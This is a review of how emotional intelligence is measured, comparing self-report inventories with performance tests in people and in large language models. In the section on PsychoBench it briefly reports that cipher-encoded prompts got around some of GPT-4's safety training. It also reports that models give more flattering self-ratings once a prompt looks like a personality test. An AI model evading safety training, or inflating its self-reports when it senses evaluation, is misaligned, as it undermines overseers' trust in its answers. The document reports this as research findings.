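# Self-reports and performance tests as measures of social and emotional competence in AI models

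## Two ways of measuring emotional competence

Emotional intelligence (EI) is the capacity to recognise, understand and deal with emotions in oneself and other people. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer published the first formal model of it in 1990, and Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller made the phrase popular. O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019) report more than thirty widely used measures in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*. Most are either self-report inventories, in which respondents rate how well statements describe them, or performance tests, in which they solve problems about emotions and a key scores some answers as better than others.

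Researchers now give both self-reports and performance tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whether either score predicts how a model will treat a distressed user or negotiate a price. Research on humans, which is decades older, gives reason for caution because people's scores on the two kinds of measure are only weakly correlated.

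### One item of each kind

The Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue) is a standard self-report inventory. On its short form, respondents rate their agreement with thirty statements on a scale from 1 to 7. *Relationships among Trait EI, Need Fulfilment, and Performance Strategies* (Barberis, Calaresi and Gugliandolo, 2019) quotes one of them, "I would describe myself as a good negotiator." Agreeing with some statements lowers the score, such as "I often find it difficult to see things from another person's viewpoint", an example from *Emotional Intelligence Mitigates the Effects of Customer Incivility on Surface Acting*. Researchers reverse the ratings on those statements and then average all thirty. A respondent who marks 6 for the negotiator statement raises her score without anyone checking whether she has ever negotiated.

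The full form of the TEIQue has 153 items across 15 facets. Some facets are clearly emotional, such as empathy, emotion perception and emotion regulation, while others, such as optimism, self-esteem and assertiveness, look more like ordinary personality traits. *The Incremental Validity of the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue)* (Andrei, Siegling and colleagues, 2015) says that high scorers on empathy "perceive themselves as" capable of taking someone else's perspective, so a high score doesn't establish that they can.

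In MacCann and Roberts's Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), from 2008, by contrast, the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses from a list of actions, a format psychologists call a situational judgement test. The instructions are to pick the most effective action, not the nicest one or the one the test-taker would take herself. In the first item, which appears with its scoring weights in *Assessing EI*, Lee falls behind schedule because a workmate fails to deliver some important information on time. Lee has four options: work harder to compensate, get angry with the workmate, explain the urgency of the situation, or never rely on that person again. Every expert on the panel chose explaining the urgency.

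### From two methods to two constructs

The two items reflect a distinction in psychological testing between typical and maximal performance, which goes back at least to Lee Cronbach's work in 1949. Typical performance is what a person usually does. Maximal performance is the best they can do when they know someone is testing them. For example, a person can be excellent at calming others down but rarely do it.

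Pérez, Petrides and Furnham (2005) complain in *Measuring Trait Emotional Intelligence* that some early researchers on emotional intelligence wrote questionnaires and others wrote tests, but they mostly ignored the difference and assumed that they were all measuring the same thing. Their findings then seemed to conflict. From 2000 onwards, K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham proposed that the findings did not really conflict, because the two methods had created two constructs (a construct is the quality that a measure is meant to capture). Trait emotional intelligence (trait EI) consists of a person's emotional dispositions and self-perceived emotional abilities, and researchers measure it by self-report. Ability emotional intelligence (ability EI) is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, and researchers measure it with performance tests.

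This scheme classifies measures by their method, whatever the content of their items. A questionnaire on which people rate their own skill at reading faces is a trait measure, even if its author meant it to measure an ability. Pérez and colleagues defend this classification by pointing out that self-report inventories of emotional intelligence (EI) correlate strongly with one another whatever theory they were based on, and that people's estimates of their own abilities correlate at only about 0.30 with their measured abilities. The scheme also leads to a testable prediction that ability EI should correlate with general intelligence, while trait EI should do so weakly or not at all.

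The methods don't match the kinds of performance as closely as this scheme implies, though. "I would describe myself as a good negotiator" is a claim about skill, not habit. Self-reports and tests therefore differ both in whether they concern usual or best conduct and in whether respondents judge themselves or are scored against a key. Researchers can separate these differences. Some workplace instruments also collect ratings from colleagues and supervisors, which measure usual conduct without relying on the person's own account. The separation is easier for language models because researchers can read the transcripts.

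### The four branches, and who decides what is correct

Mayer, Salovey and their colleague David Caruso built the best-known account of ability EI. Their model has four branches:

- perceiving emotions accurately, for instance in a face;
- using emotions to help thinking, as when someone picks the task that suits their present mood;
- understanding emotions, including how they blend and how one turns into another;
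- managing emotions in oneself and in others.

The matching test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, kept the four branches when they revised the test but renamed the second "connecting emotions", which now covers matching emotions to bodily sensations and to levels of energy and pleasantness. Joseph and Newman (2015), in *Emotional Intelligence*, see consensus on only three of the branches, with the second as the exception.

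Ability tests of emotional competence lack the undisputed answer key of an arithmetic test, so someone has to supply one. Pérez and colleagues regard this as the basic weakness of ability testing, because emotional experience is subjective and in most cases there is no clear criterion for a correct answer. Test developers have tried several ways to address the problem.

The first key was the majority answer. Mayer and his colleagues argued that emotional expression and language had evolved for communication, so what most people take an expression to mean is a fair guide to what it does mean. Critics replied that a majority key cannot be used to identify someone who understands emotions better than the majority does. A key based on expert opinion is meant to fix that. On the original MSCEIT, if 81% of the experts had chosen an answer, a test-taker who chose it too earned 0.81 points. In practice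 the two keys were similar. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0*, found that 21 emotion researchers and 2,112 ordinary test-takers endorsed many of the same answers, with the experts agreeing more among themselves. This is reassuring about the key, but it doesn't show how much the experts know that the public does not.

Expert keys have flaws, and some are visible in the STEM's two sets of weights. One set gives the experts' average rating of each option, and the other gives the proportion of experts who picked it as best. The two agree for Lee's item, but not for an item in which a junior employee accuses Teo of having caused his equipment to malfunction. Learning more about using the equipment has by far the highest average rating, 4.8, but no expert picked it as the best choice. Half picked ignoring the accusation, which has an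 average rating of 2.6. A test-taker who chooses learning more therefore gets the top mark under the average ratings and zero under the proportions.

The scoring key can instead come from a theory of emotion. MacCann and Roberts used one to score a companion test, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), in which the test-taker names the emotion a situation is most likely to produce. In one item, an irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state, and the options include joy, hope and relief. According to the appraisal theory behind the test, people feel relief when something unwanted stops, so relief is correct. But the key is only as good as the theory, and psychological theories tend to fit the evidence imperfectly.

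For the 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues used "veridical scoring". Eight psychologists who had published on emotional intelligence received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each branch. They scored the options of 159 draft items, then debated the ones they disagreed on. Six items without a clear answer were removed. This is surely better than polling experts who never speak to each other. But the scoring still relies on expert agreement, with the unresolved disagreements removed, and informed people would still disagree about many real emotional problems.

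### How far the two kinds of measure agree

Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman pooled the existing studies in 2010. Their estimate of the correlation between trait and ability measures, as cited in *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), is 0.26. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The figure is a corrected one, meaning that the two researchers adjusted it upwards to allow for the noise in both kinds of measure. The standard correction for such noise is

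corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that noise does not account for. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.85, say, a corrected 0.26 would correspond to about 0.20 in the raw data.

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, so a correlation of 0.26 means the self-report inventory and the performance test share about 7% of the variance in people's scores. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the inventory has roughly a 58% chance of being in the top half on the performance test, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

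The correlations vary around this average. Pérez and colleagues list a performance test by Freudenthaler and Neubauer in which scores for managing one's own emotions correlate at 0.51 with the matching self-reports, while scores for managing other people's emotions correlate at 0.25. People may know more about their own moods than about their effect on others. If so, self-reports are less useful for predicting how somebody will treat a person in distress.

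Trait measures, which track ability only weakly, seem to measure mostly personality. In *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues (2017) combined 142 data sources covering 36,268 people. The general factor of personality is a statistical summary of the tendency for socially desirable traits to occur together, so that people who report being calm also tend to report being agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open. It correlated at 0.85 with trait EI and at 0.28 with ability EI, which correspond to about 72% and 8% shared variance. Because the correlation with trait EI was so high, they suggested that the general factor and trait EI might be the same thing.

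Researchers disagree about whether the general factor reflects real social effectiveness or is largely an artefact of questionnaires, produced by respondents who agree with anything flattering. Supporters of the artefact view can point to experiments in which the factor shrank when researchers reworded the items more neutrally. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that people who score high on the factor also get better ratings from classmates, and that scores are related to how often someone has been arrested. This is a strong reply when the respondents are people, because it is hard to see how flattering answers on a form could produce either result.

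### Is one of them broken?

The correlation of 0.26 may mean that one of the two measures is faulty. Self-reports are easy to criticize. People are often poor judges of their own emotional abilities, and O'Connor and colleagues note that they can fake a good score when an employer will see it. The correlation is also close to the 0.30 that psychologists find when people estimate their own abilities in general, about what we would expect if trait inventories were bad ability tests. Joseph and Newman report that women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on ability tests (0.52), but that the sexes score almost the same on self-reports (a gap of 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the type of inventory). If the tests are right, either men overrate themselves or women underrate themselves.

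The tests have defects too. Besides the trouble with scoring keys, the original MSCEIT measured people of high ability imprecisely, and critics have pointed out that it does not cover the ability to express emotion or regulate one's own. O'Connor and colleagues advise readers with no particular preference to start with a trait measure.

The other reading is that both measures work but measure different things. Researchers who treat emotional intelligence as a trait and those who treat it as an ability have converged on this view. In the trait tradition, Petrides and Mavroveli hold that self-report inventories capture perceptions about emotion that are generally unrelated to skill. In the ability tradition, Mayer and Caruso (2025), in *Emotional intelligence and socioemotional attributes*, accept that both kinds of measure are valid for distinct purposes and want to drop the name "emotional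 intelligence" from the self-reports. Joseph and Newman identify a "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

The second reading fits the correlations better. If trait inventories were just noisy ability tests, they would correlate weakly with everything, but they correlate at 0.85 with the general factor of personality, so they measure something well. A measure can be distinct from ability and still largely reflect self-flattery, however, so deciding which measure to trust for a given purpose requires comparing scores with what people do.

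### Giving the measures to a language model

For a self-report inventory, the researcher puts a statement and the rating scale into the prompt and asks the model for a number. She usually repeats this several times because the model's output varies from run to run, then scores the answers as she would a person's. For a performance test, she gives the model a situation and a set of options, asks it to choose the most effective one, and compares its choice with the answer key. Items with photographs or video require a model that accepts images, so text-only studies tend to test understanding and managing emotions more than perceiving them.

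The two tasks are much alike for a model because in both it reads a short text and outputs a single symbol. Neither resembles a conversation. Suppose a model rates itself 7 out of 7 for seeing other people's viewpoints and also picks the right option for Lee. A user then writes that a colleague has let her down again and that she is ready to quit. With no options to choose from, the model has to work out from a few lines whether she wants advice or only wants to be heard, write a suitable reply, and then handle whatever she writes back. Describing itself, picking the right answer and acting well in a conversation are different tasks, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at another.

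Psychologists use the term predictive validity for how well scores on a measure forecast a criterion, the real behaviour or outcome the measure is meant to predict. It has to be tested empirically. For a model, the criterion might be how much better distressed users feel after talking to it, or the price it obtains in a negotiation. A self-report inventory could have high predictive validity even if its scores were unrelated to ability, while a performance test with an impeccable answer key could fail to predict any outcome of interest.

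For AI models, the correlation between self-reports and performance tests can be measured in two ways. A between-model correlation measures whether models that score higher on one also score higher on the other. A within-model correlation measures whether the two scores change together in a single model as its settings or prompts change. Suppose three models rate their own empathy at 4, 5 and 6 and get 60%, 70% and 80% of a test right. The between-model correlation is perfect. A researcher then gives the first model persona prompts, which instruct it to act as a described character. It rates its empathy at 6.5 as a warm counsellor and 2 as a blunt accountant, but its test score stays within about a point of 60%, with no pattern. The within-model correlation is about zero. A between-model correlation therefore doesn't show whether a persona prompt that changes a model's self-rating will also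 change its test score.

The human correlation of 0.26 was calculated across different people, so it should be compared with the between-model correlation, which is also the harder one to estimate. A researcher needs about 114 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26 at the usual significance level. With ten models, only a correlation above 0.63 would be statistically significant. Models from one company also often share training data and methods, so ten of them may provide fewer than ten independent cases.

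## Which kind of measure predicts helping and bargaining in people

Self-reports and performance tests correlate at 0.26, so either kind of measure could predict behaviour well, or neither could. Psychotherapy is a good setting for testing this because some therapists get consistently better results than others and each sees many clients. The clients also report their own symptoms, so the outcome doesn't depend on what the therapists think of themselves.

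### Replying to a difficult client

Timothy Anderson, a psychologist at Ohio University, and his colleagues developed the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills (FIS) task to measure how well someone responds to a client who is hard to help. They took awkward moments from recordings of real therapy and hired actors to re-enact them facing the camera. In the standard version, the test-taker watches eight clips, two for each of four clients, and each clip lasts a minute or two. One client is angry and says "You can't help me." Another barely talks. A third defers to the therapist on everything, and the fourth is controlling and blames other people, including the therapist. At a set moment, the test-taker has to reply aloud as if she were the therapist, and her first attempt is recorded.

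Trained raters then score every reply from 1 to 5 on eight skills: verbal fluency, emotional expression, persuasiveness, hopefulness, warmth, empathy, the ability to form a bond with the client, and the ability to repair that bond when it is strained. Early versions had ten items. The raters follow a manual but have no list of correct replies, so their scores could differ. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*, the protocol for a German training trial, cites a meta-analysis in which agreement between raters nearly always fell between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

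In this performance test, the test-taker has to produce a good response on the spot to somebody unpleasant, whereas in a multiple-choice STEM item like Lee's she only has to recognise one. Personnel psychologists call such a test a work sample, because it reproduces a piece of the job.

In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) gave the task to 25 therapists at a university counselling centre. The therapists' 1,141 clients had filled in a 45-item symptom questionnaire before each session. The therapists also completed the Social Skills Inventory (SSI), a 90-item self-report about how expressive, sensitive and controlled they are with other people.

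Clients improved by about one point a session on average, on a scale where psychologists treat 14 points as a reliable change. The estimates for individual therapists ranged from 0.27 to 1.29 points a session. The researchers left the therapist at 0.27 out of the later analyses because that estimate was so far below the others. Among the remaining 24, FIS scores predicted how fast clients improved, but SSI scores did not. The simple correlation between therapists' FIS scores and their clients' rate of improvement was 0.47.

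That correlation is large, but the sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.73. The benefit to any one client also looks modest. Each extra point on the task went with roughly 0.03 points of extra improvement per session. Clients of a therapist who scored one standard deviation (4.5 points) above average would therefore improve by a little over one extra point across the average course of nine sessions. The difference between clients of the best and worst scorers in the study would be four or five points.

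"Predicted" also overstates the result, because about 77% of the session data came from before the therapists took the test. Perhaps years of success with clients had made some therapists better at the task.

McClintock, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *A prospective study of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills as a predictor*, measured skills before outcomes, as a study of prediction should. They tested 44 clinical psychology trainees in the first weeks of training, more than a year before the trainees began seeing clients. There were 117 clients, according to Slavin-Mulford (2016) in *Therapist Characteristics that Impact Outcome*. Clients of trainees with higher FIS scores again improved faster. *The professional and personal characteristics of effective psychotherapists*, a review of 31 studies by Heinonen and Nissen-Lie, reports that the SSI again predicted nothing.

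The advantage was present in therapies of 4, 8 and 12 sessions, weaker at 16 and gone by 20. Skilful replies may help clients improve sooner, with the other therapists' clients catching up later. Or the clients who stay for 20 sessions may be the ones whom no therapist could help quickly. Few of these therapies went past 16 sessions, so there is little evidence to show which explanation is right.

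### A trial that favours the questionnaire

The third study of this kind is a randomised trial. Its details support the FIS task less well than those who cite it usually suggest. Slavin-Mulford, for instance, takes the trial to show that FIS predicts outcomes while training does not.

In *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* (2015), Anderson, Crowley and colleagues recruited 23 doctoral students as therapists, 11 in clinical psychology and 12 in fields such as biology, chemistry and history. Forty-five distressed undergraduates each met one of them for seven sessions, and another 20 received no treatment. Clients improved by 1.39 points a session with therapists who had high facilitative interpersonal skills, compared with 0.62 with those who had low skills. Whether the therapist had any clinical training made almost no difference to how much clients improved.

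But the researchers had sorted the therapists mainly by questionnaire. They kept only applicants in the top or bottom quarter on the SSI, then used the performance task as a final test for the high group, which moved only two people. The "high FIS" therapists were therefore people who described themselves as socially skilled and then scored above average on the task. When Anderson and colleagues entered the two scores separately in an exploratory analysis, the self-report predicted symptom change and the FIS ratings did not, the reverse of the 2009 result.

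The researchers offer several explanations. Excluding the middle half of the SSI distribution may have distorted the comparison. The trial also used an early version of the rating method, because it was run before the 2009 study, though published later. And the two scores correlated at 0.60 in this group, which made it hard to separate their effects. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. Two studies favour the performance task over the SSI and one favours the SSI, with 91 therapists in total across the three.

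The wider evidence tends to favour performance tests over self-reports. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie describe another observer-rated task, in which trainees discuss a provocative therapy video in a group. Trainees with better ratings later had better outcomes in both cognitive-behavioural and psychodynamic therapy. A study of 92 therapists giving an eight-session treatment found a link between SSI scores and depressive symptoms that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

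In all these comparisons, the SSI asks about social life in general while the FIS task is about therapy, so the task may predict better because of its subject rather than because it is a test. A fairer comparison would use a questionnaire about therapeutic work. Such questionnaires do predict outcomes, but inconsistently. In the studies that Heinonen and Nissen-Lie reviewed, therapists with little confidence in their basic relational skills did worse in short therapies, but those who claimed more advanced relational skills got worse results with severely distressed patients. Professional self-doubt predicted better results among experienced therapists but worse results among trainees, which makes it hard to use for selecting people.

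Among performance measures, the evidence from therapy supports work samples but offers little support for multiple-choice tests of emotional intelligence. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie found only a couple of small studies of therapists' emotional intelligence. In one, scores on a performance-based test mattered mainly in combination with neuroticism. Trainees who were prone to negative emotion did better with clients if they also scored high on the test.

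### Feeling empathy and expressing it

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment called Lend an Ear with 968 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The participants first completed two self-report measures of trait empathy. Each then had three text chats of about four minutes with a partner in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or a parent. The partner was OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing a character with a written background story.

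This produced 2,904 conversations. Between chats, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach, another watched two short videos about empathic listening, a third got both, and a control group got neither. GPT-4o also served as the LLM judge (a language model used to rate replies) and scored the participants on six behaviours. Encouraging the partner to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding raised the total score. Giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing the partner's feelings lowered it.

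Trait empathy explained between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variance in these scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 at most. With 968 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09, so its null result is far more informative than one from 24 therapists. Correcting for measurement error would still leave a weak correlation, no more than about 0.13 even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.5.

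Participants were little better at judging the conversations they had just finished. Afterwards, 87% reported that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o rated only 9% that highly. Harsh scoring could explain that gap, but the self-ratings also failed to distinguish better conversations from worse ones. Their correlation with the scores was about 0.16 for encouraging the partner to talk and nearly zero for overall empathy and for showing understanding.

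Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but lack the means to express it. The coaching results fit that account. Brief feedback from the AI coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, and the biggest changes were that people asked more questions and gave less advice.

The criterion is the weak point because nobody in distress took part and the same model played the sufferer and scored the replies. Kumar and colleagues checked the scores by showing 150 people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, the readers picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 73% at five points and 93% at ten. So readers did notice large differences, but they were onlookers. The researchers suggest that people who receive support judge it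 generously and may feel heard as soon as they detect a wish to comfort them. If that is right, trait empathy could matter more to a recipient than to a judge of technique.

A study with trained human observers found a somewhat stronger link. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trait Empathy and State‐Level Emotion*, gave a typed version of the FIS task to 96 students who were interested in helping professions. Trait empathy correlated at 0.23 with the observers' ratings. The students' ratings of their own replies, made after the task, correlated with the observers' ratings at 0.43. This makes sense because students who have just written eight replies have better evidence about them than a general empathy questionnaire provides. But their self-ratings also depend partly on how anxious they felt. Anxiety during the task correlated at −0.53 with the students' self-ratings and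 at only −0.24 with the observers' ratings.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the idea behind the FIS clips. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie suggest that differences between therapists may show only in challenging situations. Anderson and colleagues also included clips in which the client made no particular demands. The students replied slightly worse to the difficult clients, but scores on the two sets correlated at 0.91, so the ranking barely changed.

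With 96 people, the true value behind that 0.23 could lie anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.41. A much larger body of evidence suggests it is near the low end. *Are Self-Report Cognitive Empathy Ratings Valid Proxies for Cognitive Empathy Ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) pooled 85 studies, with more than 14,000 participants, that compared self-ratings with test performance. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and tests of it include naming the emotion in a photograph. Self-ratings explained about 1% of the variance in test performance, a correlation of roughly 0.1, which is well below the 0.26 for emotional intelligence as a whole.

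### Bargaining

A negotiation has more than one outcome, and a measure can predict one but not the others. Suppose a buyer and a seller are settling a price and a delivery date, and the buyer mostly cares about speed. If the seller delivers early in return for a higher price, both gain. Negotiation researchers call the total gain the value created, and each side's share of it the value claimed. A third outcome, subjective value, includes how satisfied the two are with the deal and with each other. A seller can always make the buyer happier by lowering the price, so the buyer's satisfaction is not evidence that the seller bargained well.

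In a meta-analysis, *On the Role of Personality, Cognitive Ability, and Emotional Intelligence in Predicting Negotiation Outcomes*, Sudeep Sharma, William Bottom and Hillary Anger Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all had some predictive validity. They treated economic and subjective outcomes separately. Their findings challenged researchers' long-held assumption that stable differences between people hardly mattered in negotiation. Therseults support emotional intelligence as a predictor of bargaining outcomes, but they don't settle whether to measure it by questionnaire or by test.

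In an earlier study, *Reading Your Counterpart* (2007), Elfenbein and her colleagues tested how well participants in Singapore identified the emotions in posed photographs of faces, then had them take part in a buyer–seller exercise. Sellers who recognised more of the expressions created more value and also claimed more of it. The researchers point out that previous negotiation studies had mostly relied on self-reports. Their result is encouraging for tests, though less convincing because it did not hold for buyers.

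A self-report has also predicted success in bargaining. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Adam Galinsky and colleagues, 2008) used a questionnaire that separates perspective-taking, the habit of considering how things look to someone else, from concern for them. Participants negotiated the sale of a petrol station. No price was acceptable to both sides, so a deal required some other arrangement. Negotiators who rated themselves higher on perspective-taking were more likely to find one, while self-rated concern gave no such advantage. In a further experiment, the researchers told some negotiators to concentrate on what the other side was feeling. Their counterparts were the most satisfied with how they had been treated, but this approach was not the best way to reach a deal.

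In bargaining, unlike in therapy, the evidence gives no strong reason to prefer either method. The quality a questionnaire measures seems to matter at least as much as the method. The everyday word "empathy" covers two qualities, one that helps a negotiator find agreements and another that mostly pleases the other side.

### Where self-report does better

Therapists and negotiators both benefit from doing something well at a particular moment. Other outcomes depend more on what someone does every day, or on how her life feels to her. Self-report has advantages for predicting these outcomes, because other people don't see most of a person's moods.

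Two meta-analyses show the contrast. In *Emotional Intelligence Predicts Academic Performance* (2020), Carolyn MacCann, a co-author of the STEM, and her colleagues pooled results from more than 42,000 students. In *The Relation between Emotional Intelligence and Subjective Well-being* (2016), Nicolás Sánchez-Álvarez and colleagues pooled results on happiness and life satisfaction. Both analyses separated performance tests from questionnaires that ask people only to rate their emotional abilities, and from "mixed" questionnaires that add traits such as optimism or motivation.

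| Criterion | Performance test | Self-rated abilities | Mixed inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic performance (MacCann and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Subjective well-being (Sánchez-Álvarez and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Tests predict academic performance twice as well as self-rated abilities do, but self-rated abilities predict well-being better. None of the correlations is large, and even the strongest one for academic performance accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

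Mixed inventories seem to predict job performance well, but they add almost nothing to what seven more familiar variables already predict. In *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?*, Dana Joseph, Daniel Newman and two colleagues (2015) estimated that inventory scores correlate at 0.29 with supervisors' ratings, down from the 0.47 that Joseph and Newman had reported in 2010. The seven variables (conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, general intelligence, ability EI, belief in one's own effectiveness and self-rated performance) together accounted for about 62% of the variance in the inventory scores. Controlling for them reduced the link with job performance to −0.02.

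Anyone who already has a personality questionnaire and an intelligence test would gain little by adding a mixed inventory. An employer can still find one useful as a single questionnaire if it captures a mixture of traits that predicts performance, whatever its label. One can also fairly object that the controls are too strict, because they remove ability EI and belief in one's own effectiveness, which mixed inventories are partly meant to measure. But neither point shows that the 0.29 reflects emotional skill.

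### How much is shared method?

Two questionnaires completed by the same person can correlate for reasons unrelated to their subject. Someone who describes herself in flattering terms will do so on both. If this habit accounts for a share *m*₁ of the variance in one set of scores and *m*₂ in the other, and is unrelated to everything else they measure, then it adds

√(*m*₁ × *m*₂)

to the correlation between them. Psychologists call this shared-method inflation.

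People's habit of rating themselves favorably could easily explain why mixed inventories correlate with well-being at 0.38 and performance tests at only 0.22. If that habit accounted for 16% of the variance in both the inventory and the well-being questionnaire, it would produce the 0.16 gap on its own. Nobody knows the true share, but 16% is plausible. The content also overlaps, since inventory items about optimism are already items about well-being. The 0.22 correlation is more trustworthy because only the well-being score depends on the test-taker's opinion of herself.

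In the 2015 therapy trial, the results depended on who did the rating. The therapists' self-reported social skills predicted changes in their own ratings of their working relationships with clients, but not changes in the clients' ratings of the same relationships. The gap was wider for a self-report scale of sociability, which strongly predicted the therapists' ratings but neither the clients' ratings nor their symptoms. If Anderson and colleagues had asked only the therapists, sociability would have seemed to strongly predict who does the job well. The SSI's link with symptoms in that trial is harder to dismiss, because the clients reported the symptoms.

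Shared method cannot explain the 0.29 correlation with job performance, because employees fill in the self-report and supervisors rate their performance. Supervisors may still rate likeable employees generously, but that is a separate source of bias.

Performance tests can also benefit from shared method, although critics of self-report mention this less often. An emotional intelligence test and a school exam both present questions with better and worse answers, and both reward careful reading and good reasoning. MacCann and colleagues controlled for general intelligence and the main personality traits. Performance tests then explained a further 1.7% of the variance in academic performance, self-rated abilities 0.7% and mixed inventories 2.3%, so the tests no longer predicted academic performance better than mixed inventories did.

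The FIS studies are the least exposed to this problem. In the 2009 study, the raters worked at different universities from the counselling centre, didn't know who the therapists were, and received the client data only after they had finished rating. The clients didn't know how their therapist would respond to an actor on a screen. The test and the criterion involved the same task, replying to someone who is unhappy and may be difficult.

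## What models say about themselves on questionnaires

A language model will rate its own empathy even though it usually has no record of its past conversations, whereas a person can draw on years of memories of other people. The meaning of the model's rating depends partly on how researchers obtain it.

### Giving an inventory to a model

PsychoBench, a collection of thirteen psychological scales, shows the basic procedure. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, gave it to five models, including GPT-4 and two small versions of Meta's Llama 2, all of which newer models have since replaced. The prompt allowed the model to reply only with numbers, because models often declined to discuss their feelings. It then explained what each number meant and listed the statements to rate. The researchers shuffled the statements, ran each scale ten times and averaged the scores.

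Three of the scales are self-report inventories about emotion. On a ten-item empathy scale scored from 1 to 7, GPT-4 averaged 6.8, compared with 4.9 for 366 employees in southern China. On the Emotional Intelligence Scale, which runs from 33 to 165, it averaged 151, compared with 125 for men and 131 for women. It also scored higher than people on all four parts of the Wong and Law scale: recognising one's own emotions, recognising other people's, using emotions and regulating them. Huang and colleagues classed these scales as ability tests and concluded that models have "a notably higher EI than the average human", but the scores show only that GPT-4 described itself more favourably than people did.

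Other results in the same study also make the conclusion doubtful. One questionnaire has a "Lying" scale of 21 questions, such as whether all your habits are good ones, to catch respondents who present themselves too favourably. People score about 7 on it, and GPT-4 scored 18. When the researchers wrote the prompts in a simple letter-substitution cipher, which gets around some of GPT-4's safety training, its empathy score fell to 4.6, slightly below the human average. Its scores were unstable even without the cipher. Its ten totals on the Emotional Intelligence Scale had a standard deviation of 18.7, more than the spread among the people in the comparison group, even though the researchers had set the randomness of its output to the minimum and varied only the order of the statements.

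Later researchers changed the procedure to reduce such effects. Many put each statement in a separate prompt, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Many also present each statement twice, with the options in opposite orders, because some models favour an option for its position in the list. A model that always picked the first of five options would score 5 in one order and 1 in the other, for an average of 3. That average favours neither end of the scale, but it reflects only the model's habit of picking the first option.

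Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, measured how much these details matter. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and changed the prompts in ways that should make little difference. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people who answered both versions. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt also left most answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options made the models much less consistent. In the worst cases, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 28% of the time on the racism questionnaire.

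### The case for the method

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues give the most thorough defence of questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and the other with 44, on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

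Calculating a correlation requires scores that vary, but a single model answering in a single way provides only one score per trait. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore put a short biography before each item, with details such as a favourite food or a parent's job, and told the model to answer in character. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. For each item, they recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than asking it to write out an answer.

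In base models, which are trained only to predict text, scores for a trait on one questionnaire were essentially uncorrelated with scores for the same trait on the other. Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, made the correlations much stronger. They averaged 0.28 in the tuned version of the small Mistral 7B, 0.59 in Llama 2-Chat 7B, and 0.90 in both GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. The larger tuned models also reproduced links that psychologists find in people, such as lower aggression among agreeable respondents.

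Prompts could also shift the scores. The researchers' prompts described a character with adjectives at nine levels of intensity, using qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the requested level and the resulting score had a rank correlation of at least 0.80. The same kind of prompt also changed the social media posts that models wrote.

This is good evidence that large tuned models can describe a character consistently. But all 1,250 respondents are the same model under different prompts, so the correlations do not show that one model is more agreeable than another when neither has a character to play. Jung and colleagues add that the results may depend on which biographies the researchers chose. The same model also filled in the questionnaire that measured aggression, so the shared method may have inflated the link.

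### Flattering answers and human norms

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested for it by varying how many personality questions a model received, since more questions make it more obvious that the prompt is a personality test. Llama 3 shifted toward more flattering answers by 0.98 human standard deviations and GPT-4 by 1.20, which would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. PsychoBench listed all of a scale's statements in one prompt, so it was especially likely to produce flattering answers.

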